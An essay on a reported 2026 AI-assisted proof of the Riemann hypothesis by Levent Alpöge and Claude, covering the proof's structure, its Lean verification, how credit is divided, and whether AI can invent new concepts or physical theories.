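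In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recounts Tao's forecasts. By his account, Tao said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. On a podcast in October, five weeks before the proof appeared, Tao said the hypothesis was still out of reach for current AI systems. He guessed that people and AIs working together would make further progress around 2050.

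Tao was badly wrong about the date, but the March remark allowed for two kinds of proof. One was a new connection between old areas, which is close to what Alpöge and Claude seem to have found.

Few others predicted the date more accurately. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in July users of the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in 2035.

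### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

One warning came on October 6, when OpenAI's release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It states that for some fixed δ > 0, no zero has a real part greater than 1 − δ, so all the zeros are at least δ from the right-hand edge of the strip they occupy. (*Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) covers the definitions and some consequences.) Earlier results excluded zeros only from a region that gets thinner higher up the strip, so zeros could still have had real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

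The fixed distance can be tiny. Recent work on Artin's primitive root conjecture, which concerns, among other things, how often 1/p has the longest possible repeating decimal for a prime p, had ruled out zeros with real parts above 0.999999 for a family of functions related to zeta. Six days after OpenAI's release, Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, used the same strategy with an AI prover and got δ = 1/6,000 for the ordinary zeta function and its relatives in every number field. This δ makes the bound on the error in counting primes smaller than x by a factor of about $x^{1/6000}$, which reaches 10 only when x has 6,001 digits.

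The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that "the vast majority of consequences" of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one, presumably because many arguments only need the error to be smaller than x by some fixed power, no matter which.

Number theorists analyzed this proof within two weeks. Quanta Magazine reported that, contrary to long-held expectations, it introduced no new concepts and worked by finding hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." He and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of its techniques, as Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* also describes, so they perhaps knew the ideas better than most people did. At least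 one ingredient is decades old. The hardest part of Thorner's version was translating into Lean a theory of highly symmetric functions, called metaplectic forms, that David Kazhdan and Samuel Patterson published in 1984.

### Stepanov's argument

The proof of the full hypothesis developed from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for the finite problem Weil had already solved. That problem involves counting the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo a prime p, which means keeping only remainders after division by p. One expects about p solutions, because the right-hand side is a square for about half the values of x, and each nonzero square has two roots. For this equation, the finite version of the Riemann hypothesis states that the count differs from p by at most 2√p. Modulo 5, for example, there are 8 solutions, so the difference is 3, which is within the limit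 of about 4.5.

Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero at every x for which the right-hand side is a nonzero square. It is zero many times at each of these points, in the sense that (x − 1)³ is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero M times at each point, there are at most D/M such points.

Higher values of M require a larger D. Leaving out constants, the best choice of polynomial shows that the number of points exceeds p/2 by at most about

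$$M + \frac{p}{M}$$

If p is near a million, M = 1 gives an error of about a million, which makes the bound useless, and M = 100,000 gives an error of about 100,000. The best choice is the square root of p, M = 1,000, which gives an error of about 2,000. The argument gives only an upper bound on the count, but applying the same bound to the x that give nonsquares gives a lower bound, since the total number of x is fixed.

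The method fails at the first step for ordinary whole numbers. Mathematicians check whether a polynomial has a repeated zero by differentiating it, but nobody has a suitable way to differentiate a whole number such as 12. Without derivatives, multiplicity, the number of times something is zero at a point, has no obvious meaning.

### Chains of theta lifts

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a tool from the theory of automorphic forms. An automorphic form is a function with so many symmetries that a small piece of it determines the rest, and its coefficients often contain information about primes. A theta lift is a standard way to turn an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group. In the proof, each lift starts from the result of the one before and takes the place of one repeated zero in Stepanov's polynomial. For a sum over primes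 up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about a thousand if X is a million. The same square root gave Stepanov the best value of M.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into three steps. First, the chains of lifts, together with a great deal of other number theory, give an upper bound on a sum over primes. Analysis then shows that no zero can have a real part above 1/2. Finally, a symmetry of the zeta function pairs each nontrivial zero whose real part is below 1/2 with one whose real part is above it (0.3 with 0.7, for example), so no nontrivial zero can have a real part below 1/2 either.

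For the ordinary zeta function, the sum is

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

where Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The last two terms remove the growth one would expect from perfectly regular primes. At y = 10 the sum over prime powers is 9.11, the other terms are −23.03 and 15.77, and only about 1.9 is left.

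The hard part is to show that a positively weighted combination of such sums stays below $y^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, for any small ε, at every point of certain windows from Y to $Y^{3/2}$, where Y can be as large as one likes. A zero off the critical line would break this bound. For example, a zero with real part 0.7 and imaginary part 1,000 would add a wave to G with a height of about $y^{0.7}$ divided by a million. With ε about 1/180, the bound is $y^{0.55}$. The wave's height would exceed this once y passed $10^{40}$, so the bound on any later window rules the zero out. No lower bound is needed, because the wave oscillates between positive and negative values.

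Other waves might hide the crest, so the real proof uses an integral transform that picks out one zero at a time. Because the weights are positive, the combination can't cancel the contribution of the zero being tested.

The guide describes the two later steps as well understood, so any new concept in the proof is probably in the work that establishes the ceiling, which people understand least. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft explanation written with three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from the ceiling. It reduces the ceiling to thirteen statements but proves none of them outright.

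### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof on November 20 only as Lean code, with a four-page note. The code has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

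The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Experts had long ago vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved to reject false proofs, which addresses the kind of bug that let through the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

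The code also proves the generalized hypothesis, for the functions that determine how primes are distributed in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Cook (2026) reports in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* that a further extension was still open on December 1.

The proof's 17 million lines are a poor measure of how much mathematics the hypothesis needs. Alpöge had written that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted inflating the number as a joke, and that the real figure was about 60,000. He also said that most of the argument was probably unnecessary. On November 25, after five days of rewriting, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in a readable edition of 300,000 lines and a compact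 one of 76,000. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original proof. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers, and all of them accepted it.

### What Alpöge supplied and what Claude supplied

Almost everything known about the division of labor comes from the note by Alpöge, a number theorist who had planned since his student days to work on this problem. Claude compiled the note's timeline, which runs from October 6, when OpenAI's release came out, to November 16. Alpöge says he recognized one of the release's arguments as Stepanov's method without multiplicity.

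Alpöge had also been working with Claude on a toy version of the problem in finite number systems, where they had a new and very simple proof of a known theorem. He says he saw that two ideas from the toy version should be combined and, in words Mowshowitz quotes, "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting." Then, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He writes that he has little mastery of automorphic forms for larger symmetry groups, on which the proof depends. He was partly paraphrasing Claude's summary for the parts where Claude is the expert, and he warned that his descriptions might need correcting.

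It is less clear who thought of the chain. Maier reads the note as crediting Claude with the whole idea of imitating multiplicity by theta lifts, but Alpöge wrote only that ideas from the toy version "led us to examine chaining theta lifts" and that Claude suggested the length √X. That suggestion is impressive, but someone who knew Stepanov's proof and already thought of each lift as one unit of multiplicity might well have guessed it. The harder idea was to treat lifts as multiplicity at all, and there Alpöge wrote only "us", without specifying who had the idea.

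In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. It seems safe to say that Alpöge chose the direction, carrying Stepanov's argument over to the whole numbers, and that Claude did most of the work to make that possible. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about what an AI would find if nobody gave it a direction.

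### Zador's map of five proofs

Zador, working with Claude, tried to measure how widely the proof ranges over mathematics by comparing five proofs written in Lean. Two are AI proofs, Alpöge's proof and OpenAI's proof on Navier–Stokes. The other three come from people: Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lennart Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and a 2023 proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture by Tao and three colleagues. Zador sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic, then assigned each Lean file to a field by its name and the names of the results it contains.

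The Riemann proof was the broadest on both measures. Its steps covered an effective number of 12 fields, which accounts for how evenly the steps are spread. A proof split evenly between two fields would score 2, while one with 99 percent of its steps in a single field would score barely more than 1. When one step of the Riemann proof used another, the two were from different fields 29 percent of the time.

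This fits what mathematicians say about the proof. On the day the proof appeared, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, from a very early analysis, it seemed to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of links between number theory and automorphic forms. But five proofs are a small sample, and file names are a crude guide to content. The sorting was even rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. A proof rewritten in a fiftieth of the lines could also give different numbers. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns readers to be careful with the map.

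A bigger problem is that the map can't show whether the proof contains a new concept. The method assigns every step to one of 35 fields, all drawn from existing papers. If Claude had invented something as new as the metric tensor once was, the method would have put its file in whichever old field had the most similar vocabulary. Breadth doesn't imply a lack of new ideas either. Nobody calls Wiles's proof a mere search, though it is famous for connecting two subjects, elliptic curves and modular forms.

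### Deep Blue or Move 37

Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. On this view, the axioms imply every theorem, and proving one means finding a route through an enormous tree of arguments. Zador thinks that only an AI that has learned from the literature of every field can search the whole width of the tree. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Tristan Buckmaster (2026) recalls making the same comparison before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, when he wrote on September 7 that mathematics had reached a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

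The comparison with Deep Blue is right about the outcome but misleading about the method. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and scored each with a formula that its engineers had tuned. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, whereas a step in a proof can introduce any definition or intermediate claim, and there is no comparable formula for scoring an unfinished argument. In its unsuccessful August attempt on the hypothesis, Claude tried 650 ideas, which is a lot for a mathematician but very few for a brute-force search.

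Yates prefers the example of Move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, but the system had also learned from games against itself and rated the move as good. This seems a better comparison, because learned judgment produced an option that experts would have passed over, and search then supported it.

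Chess and Go, however, have fixed rules and a defined way to win. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI could "solve" mathematics as many people say it has solved these games. Tao gave a reason to doubt it in the October lecture: there are infinitely many problems, of unbounded difficulty, and most of those at the frontier were still unsolved even after massive spending on computing.

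### Two readings of the proof

On one reading, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis by searching widely among old ideas. Everything experts have identified in the proof so far existed before 2026: Stepanov's method, theta lifts, the Langlands program, and tools for studying the symmetries of number systems. The quasi-Riemann proof, which experts do understand, also used existing ideas. If this reading is right, the vocabulary gap didn't prevent AI from solving a problem that many people thought required new concepts. A physicist's opinion that quantum gravity will need new concepts deserves somewhat less weight than it did a year ago.

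On the other reading, carrying a method from one domain to another is itself conceptual work. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, published in September, the computer scientist Sahai (2026) wrote that the AI systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas" and not just performing impressive calculations. The Lean and Mathlib communities also wrote of "the new ideas in this proof". Theta lifts are old, but using one as a unit of multiplicity appears to be new. The metric tensor was also decades old when Einstein identified it with gravity. If his step counts as a conceptual breakthrough, it seems unfair to call this use of a theta lift recombination.

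The two cases differ, though, because Alpöge and Claude knew what they were missing. They knew from Stepanov's proof that they needed something that behaves like multiplicity, and roughly how much of it. They could also tell when they had it, because Lean would accept the proof. Einstein had no comparable finished theory from which to work out what he needed. The question that Alpöge and Claude answered is also still the one Riemann asked, in the same terms, whereas general relativity replaced the question of what force pulls on the apple.

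So the first reading fits the evidence better for now, though the search was for an object to fill a known role. This resembles matching a library of mathematical structures to a list of roles in physics, which earlier looked like the most promising way for a machine to reach the metric. The Riemann proof suggests that a person and an AI can make such a match when someone has already described the role precisely, but it isn't evidence that an AI can write the description.

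The second reading could still turn out to be right. Cao and Yang count something as a new concept if it shortens many solutions and makes new ones possible. If mathematicians start using chains of theta lifts on problems unrelated to the zeta function, Alpöge and Claude will have introduced a concept, even if it didn't look like one in November. Alpöge expects the method to prove the extended hypothesis as well, but the two problems are so similar that this would be only a modest test.

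### A readable proof, and a human one

All these judgments are provisional because, as Maier points out, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end in late November, not even Alpöge. The hundreds of thousands of lemmas may contain a definition that most of the proof depends on and that nobody has noticed. A readable proof would reveal it, or might instead show that a short classical argument can replace the chains of lifts. Sernau's edition doesn't settle this, since either a better idea or the removal of waste can make a proof much shorter. People are trying to find out, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear about the proof.

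The finite problem shows how much the answer can depend on the proof. Weil's proof needed new foundations for geometry, and a mathematician in 1950 could reasonably have concluded that the theorem required them. Stepanov then used polynomials instead, and in 1973 Enrico Bombieri reduced the argument to a few pages. Strictly speaking, then, only a particular proof can need a concept. Someone may yet prove the Riemann hypothesis by constructing the geometry people had hoped for, and that proof could contain a great conceptual advance even though the theorem is no longer in doubt.

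There is a second candidate proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil wrote on his blog that Alessandro Masullo had written a proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo, who finished a doctorate under Brian Conrad in 2019, had reportedly worked on the problem for more than a decade and released the manuscript early because of Anthropic's news. The 940-page manuscript takes a different approach from Alpöge's. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems.

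Persiflage doubts that the manuscript's argument will work, but gives little weight to the AI-written reports of serious errors in it, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix. The manuscript is unfinished and nobody has verified it, so it can't yet be compared with Claude's proof. If Masullo or someone else completes it, mathematicians will be able to compare the two proofs and see whether the human one needed a concept that Claude didn't use.

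## From solving mathematical problems to making theories of nature

Whether or not the proof of the Riemann hypothesis turns out to contain a new concept, people cite results like it as a sign that AI will soon produce theories of nature as well. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI has solved mathematical problems that experts thought needed deep new ideas.
2. The ability to solve such problems is the same ability that produces fundamental theories.
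3. So AI can produce fundamental theories, or soon will.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the stability of black holes, rejects this conclusion. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), he accepts that many of AI's results are correct and impressive, but denies that they show AI can invent new concepts and theories. He asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" He wrote this in October, before the Riemann proof.

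### Did the problems need deep ideas?

Experts expected many of these problems to need deep new ideas, but the argument works only if they were right and AI supplied those ideas. Klainerman points out that a proof can settle a famous conjecture through a new concept, a powerful extension of existing methods, or calculations that nobody could do before. Only a new concept is direct evidence that AI can make a theory.

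Timothy Gowers is a Cambridge mathematician who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. He wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) in response to ten results OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, in August. One concerns a coloring puzzle in which a line joins every two of n points and each line gets one of k colors. With two colors, six points are enough to force a triangle whose sides all have the same color, and with three colors, 17 are enough. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of colors rises. Gowers had once worked on this problem and hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

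According to Gowers, experts are often amazed by such results at first, then look closer and find that the approach was not all that novel and that the right person, given a small hint, could have found it quite easily. He guessed that language models do best on problems where one can try many ideas until something works. He thought people were better, for the moment, at digging into a problem until they find a surprising, conceptual argument.

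Gowers expected his post to become outdated quickly, and part of it did. He had observed that AI's most notable results were mostly examples and counterexamples, but by the end of November AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis and separated VP from VNP. His description of the two-stage reaction has held up better. Number theorists reacted the same way in October, when they found only familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof.

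This weakens the argument, because if AI solves a problem with old ideas, then the problem didn't need new ones, and solving it doesn't show that AI can supply them. An optimist could still say, as with the Riemann proof, that experts overestimate how much new thinking is needed, and that AI might find a theory of quantum gravity without inventing new concepts.

Self-improving AI might produce fundamental theories of nature, but relying on existing concepts is riskier in physics than in mathematics. A proof that uses only existing concepts is as conclusive as one that introduces new ones, whereas a physical theory built from existing concepts can be consistent, fit nearly all the data and still be false. For example, Nordström's 1913 theory of gravity was compatible with special relativity but turned out to be false.

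### What mathematics provides in advance

The claim that both kinds of work use the same ability faces several objections, and some are much better than others.

Mathematicians had the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before anyone proved it, whereas Einstein had to come up with general relativity himself. One can reply that solving a hard problem also involves coming up with many statements along the way. For example, consider proving by induction that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Assuming only that the sum so far is some square isn't enough, because adding the next odd number to an arbitrary square needn't give another square. The proof works if one guesses the stronger statement that the sum is exactly n², because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². Gowers argues that searches of this kind are common throughout mathematical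 research, and AI is evidently good at them.

Still, a helper statement can be tested at once by checking whether it makes the proof work. Einstein's problem was also only partly public, since few other physicists thought it necessary to explain why all bodies fall at the same rate.

Klainerman gives an example from fluids of how much the choice of question matters. He thinks the AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations teaches us little about real fluids, because the flows it constructs are highly unphysical and probably very unstable, though nobody has shown the instability yet. It would be more useful to prove that flows stay smooth except for some rare set of starting conditions, which he calls a first step toward understanding turbulence. That problem remains open. AI is not to blame for the official question, which people wrote and which carries a million-dollar prize, but a physicist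 has to find the better one.

Another objection is that physicists are not given their axioms. Within a fixed formal system, a program that lists every possible proof will eventually reach a proof of any provable statement, and a checker like Lean will accept it. Klainerman notes that the search is usually hopelessly slow and may run forever if no proof exists. A program that listed every possible physical theory would also eventually reach general relativity, but it would have no criterion for stopping there. Einstein's requirements worked somewhat like axioms, and Lovelock's theorem shows that enough of them nearly determine the field equations, but he had to add the principle of equivalence himself.

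Tao argues that AI relies on concepts that other people spent centuries preparing. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he credits AI's success to the "very mature theories and textbooks" that mathematicians already have. This seems to me the weakest of the objections. If it counts against AI, it also counts against Einstein, who used geometry that Riemann and Ricci had built. AI has also used concepts in ways that textbooks don't recommend. OpenAI's model used towers of number fields to place points one unit apart, and no textbook listed them as a tool for that.

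Klainerman also argues that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out how their authors came to the ideas. That is mostly true, though Einstein's Zurich notebook is an exception. But a machine may not need to reach ideas the way people do. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes how his group in Cambridge tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models then learned to prove such theorems without any of the group's insights. They could learn to come up with concepts in the same way. However, they learned to prove theorems by practicing on problems with checkable answers, and nobody has a comparable supply of practice problems for concepts.

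So the second step of the argument is doubtful mainly because the theorist has to find the question and has no exact test for the answer. Mathematicians face both difficulties when they build theories instead of proving conjectures, which makes that work a much closer comparison with physics.

### Abel and Galois

Schoolchildren learn a formula for the solutions of a quadratic equation. By the mid-1500s, mathematicians had similar formulas, using only arithmetic and roots such as √ and ∛, for equations of degree three and four. Nobody could find one for degree five, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists.

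Évariste Galois, who died in 1832 at the age of 20, wanted to know which individual equations have solutions of this form. He looked at ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that keep every true relation among them true, where a relation can contain only whole numbers and fractions besides the solutions. For example,

$$(x^2 - 2)(x^2 - 3) = 0$$

has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Swapping √2 with −√2 does no harm, since both have the square 2. Swapping √2 with √3 is not allowed, because it turns the true statement (√2)² = 2 into the false statement (√3)² = 2. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the four solutions, only four are allowed.

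Mathematicians now call the allowed rearrangements the equation's Galois group. Galois found that an equation has solutions made from arithmetic and roots exactly when its group breaks down, in stages, into pieces where the order of any two rearrangements doesn't matter. For x⁵ − 2 = 0, the group has 20 members and breaks down into pieces with 5 and 4 members, so the equation has solutions of this form. For x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, all 120 rearrangements are allowed, and the breakdown stops at a piece with 60 members where the order does matter, so no combination of arithmetic and roots can express the solutions. Abel's theorem doesn't settle this particular case, because it only rules out a single formula that solves every equation of degree five.

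Klainerman uses Abel and Galois to distinguish settling a question from revealing the structure behind it. He says that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. Suppose a search program in the 1820s had been working on whether the general fifth-degree equation can be solved by radicals. Once a verifier accepted Abel's proof, the program would have moved on to another problem. Nothing in that process would have favored Galois's theory, which gives the same answer to that question. Human judges did little better, since the Paris Academy of Sciences rejected Galois's memoir as unclear in 1831, and it appeared in print only in 1846.

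A program that scores solved problems would have even more trouble with Klainerman's example of Descartes. Turning geometry into algebra did little at first except give new proofs of old theorems, so its score would have been about zero. It later helped lead to calculus and gave physicists the language for their theories.

But answering questions and building theories partly overlap. Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied how rearranging the solutions of an equation affects the known formulas for solving it, hoping to learn why those formulas stopped at degree four. Galois later drew on this work. Attempts on a specific problem often produce pieces of a broader theory. An AI that attempts thousands of problems may well produce such pieces too, though it is uncertain whether anyone would notice and build on them.

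### Definitions and conjectures from AI

Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, expects AI to do this work too. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) reports that he ended his lecture there by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years. He meant that it would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. "I believe that some version of maths as it exists today will be lost," he said. He had just announced that he was taking a break from mathematics to work at Google DeepMind.

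Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralizes young mathematicians. He objects mainly to Tsimerman's description of mathematics as a closed system. Klainerman says it looks closed only to someone who thinks its purpose is to settle famous problems in established fields, where others have already formulated the questions and developed the concepts. New questions often come from outside, especially from physics.

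Four months later, the part of Tsimerman's prediction about proofs looks very good. There is much less to report about definitions and conjectures.

In the clearest case of a definition that came out of work with AI, from 2021, people wrote the definition. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, two mathematicians at Oxford, worked with DeepMind on knots. They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, a number that describes its topology, from measurements of its geometry. The network predicted it surprisingly well, and an analysis showed that only a few of the measurements mattered. The mathematicians used these to define a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured how it relates to the signature. Their first conjecture was false, but they corrected it and proved a theorem. Geordie Williamson, who worked on another part of the same project, gave a public lecture at the Philadelphia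 congress on how such tools help people find conjectures and insight (Williamson, 2026, *AI and Humanity's Long Conversation*).

A more recent candidate is the solution of problem 1196 on the Erdős list. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number evenly divides another, such as the primes. People who had tried it began by translating it into the language of probability. Nature reports that OpenAI's GPT solved it in the original language, and Physics World also describes GPT's route as entirely different from the human attempts. A good route that every expert had missed is certainly an idea, but this one used an older vocabulary than the experts did, so it's an odd example of creating a new vocabulary.

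Physics World also quotes Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the Erdős problems. He said in May that, to the best of his knowledge, AI "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory". This field studies patterns common to many kinds of mathematical structure, and much of the work in it is finding the right definitions. In September the mathematician Daniel Litt still saw theory-building and identifying the right questions as weaknesses of the best models (Li and Litt, 2026, *Daniel Litt*). Both remarks predate the autumn's biggest results. Since then, the best candidate for theory-building by AI is probably the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, but a person helped to devise it and nobody has yet used it on a distant problem.

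No AI seems to have made, by itself, a definition or framework that mathematicians have widely adopted. This may be partly because few people have asked for one. Companies give their systems lists of open problems because everyone can see whether a problem has been solved. If a model spent a day inventing a useful definition, it would have no comparable result to show that day. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that mathematicians have a similar bias. They reward whoever proves a theorem first, although they know that much of the hard work lies in making sense of existing results. He says that other people took up the definitions and language from his own work, not the theorem. Another possible reason is that adoption takes years and the strongest models are only months old.

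M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stay poor at everything else (Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026)). The experiments on judgment suggest one answer, that models get good at whatever has a training signal. The essay *The Second Machine Turn* (2025) asked mathematicians to define precisely what a concept is. If they succeeded, a machine might be able to score concepts. Cao and Yang's formula is an attempt at this, but it needs a list of the tasks on which people will later use the concept.

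### What a proof is for

Some mathematicians think the argument from solved problems goes wrong even earlier, because it treats solving them as the goal. In September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. More than 7,000 people signed it within five days.

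Tao had explained the reasoning in August in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). Solving problems, building theories and training students used to go together, so progress on one was a good measure of progress on the others. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. An AI company that aims only to solve problems can do so without producing the other benefits.

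Tao then describes what mathematicians want from a solution. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians have to digest it and build on it. Last, and most slowly, the result goes into the textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this last stage the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up. General relativity went through a similar process. Students today derive the field equations in a few lines from the curvature scalar, without working through Einstein's coordinate restrictions of 1913.

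Tao would call a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis had only part of a proof in late November. He also warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually leave signs of it in the text, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and the interesting ones too briefly.

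*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) offers another reason why such proofs are hard to read. In its experiments, AI tended to rebuild results from the foundations where a person would cite a known shortcut, and AI proofs were more likely to differ from human ones when the proposition was more complex. Machines could also help to explain proofs, though *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that they will be much better at certifying proofs than at communicating the key ideas. The autumn's evidence is mixed, because Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof more than 200-fold in a few days, but that doesn't necessarily make the proof clear.

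De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tao in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In their view, mathematicians must be able to grasp and share a proof, because a proof lets people see for themselves that a statement is true. A formal proof that no one can follow lacks this advantage, since people have to trust the software or those who say they ran it.

The logician Ali Enayat cites Yehuda Rav, who in 1999 imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that mathematicians could use to find out instantly whether any statement is true (Enayat, 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*). Rav thought it would be a disaster because proofs contain methods, constructions and concepts that people then use elsewhere, and nobody would bother to find them anymore.

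Not everyone agrees that the goal is understanding. Gowers didn't sign the declaration, although he shares many of the worries in it. He says some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand in order to solve problems, and he doesn't think either temperament is wrong. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind and whose reply appears alongside Doğan's, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

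I find Nguyen convincing on how people use results, but less convincing on where concepts come from. People can build on a theorem without understanding its proof. But Galois's concept of a group was in his argument, and a reader would not have found it in the answer alone.

### A theory that nobody understands

An AI could also produce a theory of nature that no person can follow. Zador thinks we feel we understand something when we have a theory "small enough to run in your head". Newton's laws predicted where the planets would be and explained why, so for centuries there was little need to separate prediction from understanding. Now an AI can predict well with a model far too large for anyone to run in their head. Zador thinks a proof that mathematicians can't follow may be the mathematical version of prediction without understanding.

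A physics version of Rav's machine would correctly predict the result of any experiment. It would be immensely useful, but it would not be a fundamental theory, because it would supply no concepts or principles from which the laws follow. Like a perfect laboratory, it would give physicists results that they would still have to explain.

A harder case is a system of principles that does imply the laws but takes a billion bits to state, about as much text as a hundred long books. It could still be an excellent compression if it replaced a million times as much data. I would count it as a theory, so long as a person or machine can derive the laws from the principles and others can check the derivation. Otherwise, whether something is a theory would depend on how much a human brain can hold, which is unrelated to the physics.

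De Toffoli and Duede's objection also has less force for theories of nature than for mathematics. Physical theories never had the certainty of a proof, and people can test a theory's predictions without understanding it. For example, astronomers could photograph the 1919 eclipse to test general relativity without mastering tensor calculus.

Length is still a reason for suspicion, though, because a theory with a billion bits has many ways to fit the data by accident. It could agree with every measurement in the Solar System and still be badly wrong about black holes. If nobody could follow its principles, nobody would have much reason to trust it where it had not been tested. Physicists trusted Einstein's equation far from the Sun partly because it fits on one line, which leaves little room to adjust it.

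If the next fundamental theory is as short as the last one, its length won't stop people from understanding it. Its concepts may be very strange, and the AI may explain them badly. But curved spacetime was also strange and badly explained in 1915, and today physics students learn it in a semester.

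## Testing whether AI can rediscover relativity from old texts

A modern language model can explain general relativity well, but it has read thousands of explanations, so this doesn't show that it could have found the theory. In the Einstein test, researchers train an AI only on knowledge from before a discovery, then see whether it makes the discovery itself. Hassabis proposed the best-known version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Nature. In his version, the AI would know only what people knew by 1911 and would have to find general relativity.

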